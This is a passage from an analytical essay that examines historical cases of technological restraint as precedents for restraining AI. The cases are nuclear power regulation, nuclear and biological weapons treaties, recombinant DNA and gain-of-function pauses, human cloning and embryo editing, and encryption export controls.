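Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than expected. It had roughly doubled in the ten years to 1973, but the EIA's figures imply that total generation grew by only about 25% in the next ten. A company that had planned for another doubling would have wanted as much new capacity as it already owned, but now needed only about a quarter of that. Many of the reactors on order would have been unnecessary whatever regulators did. Koomey and colleagues also report that 40% of all cancellations came before Three Mile Island, and the EIA's table gives about the same share.

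American electricity generation grew by about two-thirds between 1983 and 2003, so weak demand doesn't explain why the halt lasted so long. Companies needed new power plants but chose coal and gas. Fossil fuels were cheap, and nuclear plants had become expensive and financially risky, partly because of regulation. Regulation therefore seems to have done more to prolong the halt than to start it.

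Management mattered too. Workers interviewed at American nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way. By contrast, St. Lucie-2 in Florida was built efficiently under the same federal regulator. It was under construction at the time of the accident but still took only six years, at $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study by Lovering and colleagues.

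Vogtle shows how much can go wrong even after a company has its licence. The two reactors cost about $35 billion, against an initial estimate of $14 billion. According to a government review cited by Pielke, the causes were incomplete engineering when construction began, late deliveries, components that failed tests and had to be redone, and a workforce with no recent experience. The owners of VC Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

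Pielke concludes that rising costs were a policy choice, because other countries avoided them. The comparison shows that nuclear power does not have to become as expensive as it did in the United States. But France, Japan and South Korea also had little domestic coal or gas, so they had stronger reasons to keep building. Nobody has worked out how much of the 35-year gap in new reactors would have occurred anyway under the rules of 1970, so the full gap is best read as an upper limit on the delay that regulation caused.

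### Whether reactor research moved abroad

Other countries took over reactor construction when the United States stopped. To that extent, American restraint changed who built reactors and did little to slow the technology. China's nuclear output has risen almost 800% in two decades, and the reported cost of its reactors fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for its first French-designed plant to about $1,300 for recent ones (both in 2010 dollars).

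But construction slowed worldwide. Lang finds that the industry added about 30 gigawatts of capacity a year in the mid-1980s, but by the mid-2010s was adding it more slowly than in 1972. Costs began to rise first in the United States, then in Canada and Europe, and later in most of the Asian countries he studied. American rules may have influenced regulators elsewhere, but the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and cheap fossil fuels also discouraged construction. Lang does not examine the causes.

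*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that Three Mile Island stifled innovation in nuclear physics as well as the growth of the American reactor fleet. But work on water-cooled reactors, the usual commercial type, continued during the gap in construction. Westinghouse developed the AP1000, the model at Vogtle, which relies on natural forces such as air convection to cool the reactor in an emergency. South Korea and China also enlarged and improved water-cooled designs they had originally imported.

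More unusual reactor types fared worse. In 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, its first for that type in nearly 60 years (NRC, 2026). Other countries mostly took over building and gradually improving existing reactor designs, while few of the alternatives reached the market anywhere. This is some evidence that followers don't automatically replace the new work that a leading country gives up, although the alternatives may have failed for technical or commercial reasons.

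### The reversal of 2025–26

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and set deadlines for its decisions. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors when they apply for a commercial licence.

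Another rule, published on 3 November, sets deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), even the most complex cases will usually follow an 18-month schedule. The government is also paying for reactors directly. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that in August the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies for small reactors at its bases.

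Rising demand for electricity is a large part of the explanation. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The executive order lists artificial intelligence among the industries that need the power. Military needs and the administration's wider campaign against regulation also played a part, so demand alone may not have been enough.

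Companies also applied to build reactors in 2007–09, but natural gas became cheap and most of them lost interest before they had put much pressure on the rules. So for most of the 35 years, few buyers were pushing against the restrictions. When large buyers returned, the government began to rewrite the rules within about a year.

Construction will take longer to recover than the rules took to change. The NRC is losing staff, and the White House has proposed cutting almost 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most experienced people had left, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The industry also has to relearn how to build. At Vogtle, crews laid concrete eight to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, although the second reactor cost less than the first.

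## Nuclear and biological weapons: treaties with and without inspection

Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their main test case because these weapons have no substitute. Some governments also wanted biological weapons, and by the mid-1970s treaties restricted both. Only the nuclear treaty came with international inspectors.

### Kennedy's warning and the count since

In *The President's News Conference* (1963), John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel probably had one by the late 1960s, and India exploded one in 1974, so there were at most seven nuclear powers in 1975. There are now nine, which WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* lists as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France,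 India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy's figures are a poor measure of what treaties achieved. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and said his forecast would come true "unless we are successful", so he was describing a world without agreements. He also based the figures on a feeling rather than a calculation.

The programmes that stopped are better evidence. Depending on the count, about 31 to 38 states have started or seriously considered a nuclear weapons programme, and only about a quarter of them have the bomb today. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, South Korea in the 1970s, Taiwan in the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil around 1990, and Libya in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

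### How nuclear control works

Nuclear arms control starts with the scarce ingredient every bomb needs, which is either plutonium, made in reactors, or uranium rich in uranium-235, usually produced in large halls of centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one bomb. In proposals to control AI through chips, the chips are the equivalent of this material.

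About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and enrichment removes the others. Removing 809 of the others leaves reactor fuel that is 3.67% uranium-235. Removing another 179 raises the share to 60%, and removing only four more raises it to the 90% that a weapon normally requires. A country with a stock of 60% uranium has therefore done nearly all the enrichment needed for a weapon.

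The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. As Lee and Nacht (2020) summarise it, states with nuclear weapons promise not to help others acquire them, and all other members promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material on their territory. In return, members share civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear states promise to negotiate about the arms race.

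Each inspected country declares its facilities and material, and inspectors check the accounts. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should then hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 512 kg, 8 kg is missing, enough for one bomb, and they must find out whether somebody took it or the measurements were wrong. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits.

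The method becomes less precise as plants get bigger. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. The method also fails at sites that inspectors don't know about. Iraq belonged to the treaty and passed its inspections in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, some of it close to buildings that inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary.

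Export controls are another barrier. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and on what conditions. Smugglers got around these controls. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

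Other measures make countries less likely to want nuclear weapons. The United States promises to defend allies such as Japan and South Korea, so they have less need for their own. When South Korea began a weapons programme anyway, the United States warned that the alliance was at risk, and South Korea backed down and ratified the NPT in 1975. A weaker promise failed to protect Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in 1994 in return for assurances about its borders. Russia invaded 20 years later.

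If treaties and inspections fail, other countries can use sanctions or force. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme after years of sanctions, but North Korea kept its bombs despite them. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in an air strike in 1981, but Iraq then put more people and money into its secret nuclear work.

### Did the treaty itself reduce proliferation?

The NPT has more than 190 members. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, points out that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. This success is narrower than it appears, because North Korea did much of its preparation as a member. It left in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

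A low rate of bomb-building among treaty members also proves little by itself, because countries choose whether to join. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, the 90 with no interest in nuclear weapons might sign a treaty while the ten that want them stay out. If five of those ten then built a bomb, no member would have built one, even though the treaty had not changed what any country did.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why researchers find this problem so hard to remove. Some members of the treaty never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, and were then hindered by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In a third group, leaders with nuclear ambitions came to power after their countries had joined, and could not leave without alarming other governments. The treaty restrains only the last two groups,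 and no government will admit to being in either.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then paired members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of doing so in any one year was 6.65% for non-members, nearly six times the 1.14% for members.

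The pairs match only on what researchers can measure, so if a government joined because it secretly had no interest in the bomb, the method would count its restraint as an effect of the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, though smaller ones could shrink it. The data are also thin, since few states have built bombs and historians disagree about when many programmes began and ended. Of the 13 earlier and similar studies CSIS counts, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

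The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but the factor of six is too uncertain to rely on. The comparison could also understate the effect of nuclear control as a whole, because export controls and American pressure applied to the non-members in the study too.

### What the test bans did to weapon development

Five months after Kennedy's warning, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because those were hard to detect from abroad and the two superpowers could not agree on inspections. Kennedy had told reporters in March that the Soviet Union accepted inspection in principle, and that the dispute was over whether to have three inspections or seven.

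The result was cleaner air and more underground testing. The United States carried out most of its 1,030 tests below ground. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes that the superpowers agreed in 1974 to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. That limit still allowed explosions about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The Soviet Union tested the largest bomb in history, of about 50 megatons, in 1961, before any of these agreements. The bans may have helped keep weapons from getting larger. But missiles were also becoming accurate enough to destroy a target with a smaller warhead, so armed forces had less use for enormous ones.

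The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including civilian ones. It has never come into force. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* explains that 44 listed states must ratify it first and that 35 have. Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

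Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known for certain to have tested nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature. Lendon (2026) reported in *Good news* that on 14 January the current period without a nuclear test became the longest since 1945. The last test was North Korea's, on 3 September 2017. The United States has not tested since 1992, and Russia has not tested since 1990, when it was part of the Soviet Union.

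A test ban cannot stop a country from building a simple bomb. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa never tested any of its six. Testing matters much more for hydrogen bombs and for warheads small enough to fit on a missile, so the ban mainly limits how advanced newcomers' weapons can become. Countries with long test records can maintain their weapons using old data, computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

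The ban therefore favours the states that tested most before it. China has carried out 45 tests, fewer than a twentieth of the American total. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. A leader has reason to keep a restriction that preserves its advantage, though rivals may resent it.

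### Threats to test and the end of New START

In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. He accused both countries of testing in secret, which they deny. A week later President Putin told the Russian military to prepare for tests.

The most specific accusation concerns a small seismic event in China on 22 June 2020. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reported that an American official saw very little chance that it was anything but an explosion, while researchers at CSIS found no conclusive evidence of one and satellite images showed no unusual activity at China's test site. The test-ban organisation detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test, but its monitors can only detect explosions equal to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the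 Hiroshima bomb. Countries can therefore suspect each other of smaller tests, and that suspicion can weaken the ban even if everyone is complying with it.

In March 2026 a State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). The large underground blast in Nevada on 30 September used chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, said it was an experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Late in the year Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, still described a global moratorium in Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, but warned that a test by any major power could set off a chain of others.

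New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired in February 2026. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, which has refused to negotiate one. The treaty's expiry doesn't directly affect how many countries have nuclear weapons.

### Iran and the loss of inspection

Iran is a greater danger to the inspection system. A 2015 agreement barred it from enriching uranium above 3.67%. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later far exceeded the limit. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA estimate in Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard.

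Iran then barred inspectors from the damaged sites, and American and Israeli forces struck its nuclear facilities again in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026. By late 2026 the IAEA had been unable to track the uranium for about 18 months, its director, Rafael Grossi, said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. He could not confirm that the programme was peaceful, but he had seen no sign that Iran was rebuilding the damaged sites.

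Iran's diplomats blame the attacks for the breakdown. Its mission to the agency argues in Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection* that normal inspection cannot resume in abnormal circumstances. The bombing probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but also left outsiders knowing much less about the material it already had. Force and inspection can work against each other, because a country whose declared sites have been bombed has less reason to declare the next one.

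### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and that perfecting cheap germ weapons would mostly help poorer countries. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its members promise to destroy any biological weapons they have, and never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except for peaceful purposes such as vaccines.

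The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for talks or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, which worked with military laboratories on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its buildings could pass for vaccine plants because vaccine production can use the same fermenters and freeze-dryers.

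In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the site, and Western scientists disagreed for years about the cause.

The matter was settled only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Bad meat could not have produced this pattern.

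By then the programme's own scientists had exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its scale. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the work. Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the visits stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered the main military laboratories.

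The convention failed to stop its most important violator for about 20 years. Inspectors might have caught the programme sooner, or at least kept it smaller. But the contrast with nuclear weapons isn't a clean test of inspection, because biology is much harder to inspect. Germs multiply, so a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small vial, and there is no scarce ingredient for inspectors to track. The NPT's inspectors also had an easier political task, since the treaty did not require the Soviet Union or the United States to open their weapons sites.

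Diplomats later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and could expose commercial secrets and defensive research.

### How many countries could have built the bomb

Barnett and colleagues take the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that bans on such technologies fail. People who think bans can last reply that far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than could have. The 44 states that must ratify the comprehensive test ban are a rough count of the countries able to build them, because they were chosen for having nuclear weapons or some potential to make them. Nine of the 44 have nuclear weapons now. The list is generous, as it includes Bangladesh, which had only a research reactor at the time. But it also includes Germany,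 Japan, Canada and Sweden, all of which could have built a bomb decades ago.

The argument that controls only delay the bomb is strongest for the states that wanted it most. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea each faced a powerful enemy, accepted the burden of a weapons programme and built a bomb. For countries with weaker motives or strong allies, controls seem to have made a lasting difference. South Korea gave up its programme more than 50 years ago and still has no bomb.

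No treaty was meant to prevent the first bomb, however. The five nuclear states that the NPT recognises had all tested weapons before it opened for signature. The NPT's record is therefore evidence about keeping a known technology from spreading, which is easier than keeping everyone from inventing it.

Biological weapons also complicate the claim that technologies are easy to restrict when substitutes exist. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons and little need for biological ones, but only the United States gave up its programme, while the Soviet Union enlarged its own. Former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors did not believe the Americans had stopped, and the convention gave neither side a way to check whether the other was complying.

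## Recombinant DNA, human cloning and embryo editing: limits that scientists supported

In July 1974, 11 American biologists asked colleagues around the world to join them in pausing some recombinant DNA experiments, though no law required it. Many biologists later supported limits on cloning people, editing embryos and making viruses more dangerous. The 1974 pause lasted seven months, but about 30 years after Dolly the sheep was cloned, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

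### Seven months without two kinds of experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, called Berg to object. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz dropped the experiment. By June 1972 she had made the joined DNA anyway. She could have been the first person to clone a gene, which means getting bacteria to copy it, but she destroyed the DNA.

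Other scientists soon did similar work with different genes. By March 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had copied joined DNA in bacteria, and by October, working with another of Berg's students, they had done the same with frog DNA. Mertz had helped show that a single enzyme made DNA easy to join, so many laboratories could now try it.

In the biologists' letter, released on 18 July 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before working with other animal DNA, so much of the field carried on.

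About 150 scientists then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the meeting in detail. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for most of the dispute that followed. On 27 February the participants agreed by a large majority that "the pause is over" and that work should resume with safeguards. Scientists had paused the two kinds of experiment for just over seven months.

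Berg writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that nobody reported a violation. His claim is still believable because the field was small and the halt was short.

The scientists also had selfish reasons to agree on safeguards. On the evening before the vote, lawyers explained who might be liable if an experiment made someone ill, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could agree on safeguards themselves.

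### How the safeguards came and went

The NIH adopted the Asilomar safeguards as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in June 1976. Riskier experiments had to use more secure laboratories, weakened microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory, or both. Few high-security laboratories existed, so the rules delayed some work long after the pause ended.

Researchers also needed to do some of the restricted experiments to find out whether the dangers were real. The evidence they did gather was reassuring, and by 1977 specialists had largely dismissed the fear that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become a dangerous germ.

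The rules were slow to change. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces the changes from a revision in December 1978. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed its requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed replacing the remaining rules with a voluntary code. The NIH's advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

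LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on that committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed research by two or three years at most. This is a rough judgement by someone who approved of the process, but it is consistent with the dates.

The restrictions ended mainly because scientists came to think the danger was small, not because a rival laboratory or country had ignored the rules. The case therefore does not show how long biologists would have held back if the early experiments had confirmed their fears.

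### Funding, reputation and profit

The original guidelines applied only to research funded by the NIH. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977, Congress considered bills that would have gone further, including a complete moratorium, but passed none.

The government could enforce the rules through funding alone, because it paid for most recombinant DNA research. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without permission to treat two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA. Although the experiments took place abroad, the NIH penalised him on his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

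Reputation mattered too, because scientists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, and in a small field the people who review a paper may know how its authors work. But informal agreements were unreliable. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, sent hybrid viruses only to colleagues who promised in writing to take precautions, and Fredrickson reports that several broke the promise.

The prospect of profit put more strain on the rules. Stanford filed a patent application on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the team kept working with the clones after discovering the mistake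 and destroyed them later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The recombinant DNA guidelines changed how Genentech made human insulin but did not stop the company from making it. Cloning natural human DNA required a laboratory of the highest security level, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover, and used it to produce human insulin in bacteria in 1978. Using an artificial gene was partly a safety improvement, since regulators worried most about unknown fragments of natural DNA.

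Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The insulin race only partly fits this view. University scientists broke the rules, while the company complied with the wording of the rules and looked for a loophole. Competition weakened restraint in both groups, and Berg himself doubts that the Asilomar model would work in fields with large commercial interests.

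### Two funding pauses on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or bacterium new abilities, often to learn which natural mutations could make it more dangerous. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year.

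In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at American government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more able to spread between them through the air. The government asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments to stop them voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

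Scientists disagreed much more about this pause than about the one in 1974. One group had campaigned for tighter limits, while another argued that the work was safe and helped countries prepare for pandemics. The pause did not cover privately funded research or experiments on other germs. The government ended it in December 2017, after three years and two months, and began to review proposals case by case.

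The United States tried again in May 2025 with an executive order that paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy, which officials were supposed to put in place within 120 days, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). They missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

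The policy appeared on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late, and turned the pause into a prohibition on federal funding. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus. The new policy is instead based on what an experiment could produce (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven dangerous results, including a germ that spreads more easily, resists treatment or infects new species.

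A rule based on an experiment's results is harder to avoid by switching to another virus, but researchers have to predict those results before running the experiment. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*, the new oversight may also reach privately funded work, and the American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks.

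How long these halts lasted depended a great deal on what would end them. The 1974 letter called for a conference early the next year, and the scientists held it on time. A pause that lasts until officials agree on a policy has no set end date, and the 2025 pause, planned for 120 days, lasted almost 15 months.

### Human cloning and edited babies

To clone an animal, scientists put the nucleus of one of its cells into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. A team in Scotland used this method to make Dolly the sheep, whose birth became public in February 1997. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. In 2001 Britain made it illegal to create a baby by cloning, and dozens of other countries have similar laws. The United States still has no such federal law, partly because members of Congress could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos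 for research.

Moral disgust was a major reason for the limits on human cloning. In polls taken after Dolly, about nine in ten Americans said human cloning was wrong, so politicians had little to lose by opposing it. The Asilomar organisers had kept moral questions off the agenda, and Berg thinks a compromise like the one reached there is impossible when people deeply disagree about morals. Moral objections can make it much easier for a country to forbid a technology, though they can also make it harder for experts to agree on how to use it safely.

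Scientists also had safety reasons to refuse to clone people. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 eggs that the Scottish team had fused with adult cells. In early 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by this method. They had placed 79 embryos in surrogate mothers, which led to two live births. A doctor who tried this with people would have to expect many miscarriages and perhaps severely ill children.

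Editing an embryo's DNA became much easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on. As *Trust in Science* points out, scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s, with private discussions, published calls for restraint and then an international conference. Berg and Baltimore helped write one of those calls in 2015.

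The Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored the limits on embryo editing. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third edited child was born the next year. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV during fertility treatment, so the medical case was weak. Several American scientists had known about his plans but had not made them public, which shows a limit of relying on a profession to police itself.

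He Jiankui was punished only after the gene-edited twins were born. No journal published his paper on them, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and none expressly allowed them.

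Companies began to test the norm in 2025. Preventive, an American start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, aims to correct inherited diseases in embryos. Both present their current work as laboratory research. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set conditions for heritable editing, although lawyers dispute whether the country's statutes allow it. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

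The norm has one exception. Since 2015 Britain has allowed doctors to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, with those of a donor. Mitochondria carry a little DNA, which daughters can pass on. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born through the method. British regulators accepted an inherited change where the purpose was narrow and the medical need was clear.

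### Did people refuse, or did nobody need it?

Barnett and colleagues discount human cloning as a precedent because its benefits would come slowly. They add that it became feasible only about a generation ago, so restraint to date proves little.

They are right about competition between countries. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait for the clones to grow up, and their upbringing might matter more than their genes. But parents could also pay for cloning, and they would have a baby within a year. The clinic would get its money even sooner.

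*In vitro* fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, gave no country a quick advantage and met strong moral opposition, yet more than ten million babies have been born through it since 1978. The lack of a quick national advantage therefore cannot by itself explain the absence of human clones. The danger of cloning and the weak demand for it explain it better. IVF helps many infertile couples have a child related to both parents, while cloning would offer an additional benefit to only a few people, at much greater risk.

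Grace lists cloning and genetic modification of people among valuable technologies that countries have barely pursued, even without an international agreement. This is reasonable evidence that restraint doesn't always need a treaty. But the value of heritable editing is uncertain, because couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually test IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. And traits such as height depend on thousands of genetic differences, far more than anyone can safely edit today.

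Unmet demand for a product would be evidence of refusal. The gain-of-function pause meets this test best, because scientists wanted to do the 21 projects it halted. Mertz's decision meets it too, since she gave up a discovery within reach. For human cloning, researchers would need to know how many people had asked clinics for it, what they would pay, and whether they still wanted it after hearing the risks.

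Comparing countries and uses of cloning would also help show whether bans are what prevents human cloning. Companies already clone horses, cattle and pets for paying customers, so there is a market for cloning where it is legal and buyers tolerate failures. If human cloning became safe and clinics in countries without a ban still didn't offer it, the law could not be the reason, and researchers would have to determine whether professional norms or lack of demand was. If clinics opened there and attracted patients from countries with bans, that would show the bans had been holding back real demand.

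Embryo editing may provide such a test sooner. Investors funded it in 2025 while most of the bans were still in force, which suggests that some of the earlier restraint was due to immature technology. If companies develop a safe method, find willing parents and still wait for permission, that will be much stronger evidence of refusal than 30 years without a human clone.

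## Export controls on encryption and on AI chips

The United States has twice tried to keep a powerful computing technology from foreign rivals. It restricted exports of strong encryption, software that anyone can copy, until 2000, and those rules failed. Its restrictions on exports of AI chips, which only a few factories can make, began in October 2022 and have held for four years. China has far less computing power than the United States, yet its best models are only months behind.

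### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, its main users were armed forces, diplomats and banks. The United States put it on the Munitions List with tanks and missiles. Companies needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad, and the department took advice from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

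The most important limit was on key length. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. From 1992 companies could quickly get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. Netscape therefore offered its web browser in two versions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for foreigners. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 computers to break a message from the export version in eight days. Three years later, a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

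The Clinton administration wanted to allow strong encryption and still be able to listen in. In April 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that used 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt calls. Companies didn't have to use the chip, but the government hoped to make it the standard by buying it in bulk. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the phones, and foreign customers had an obvious reason to avoid a product that let the US government listen in. The project had ended by 1996.

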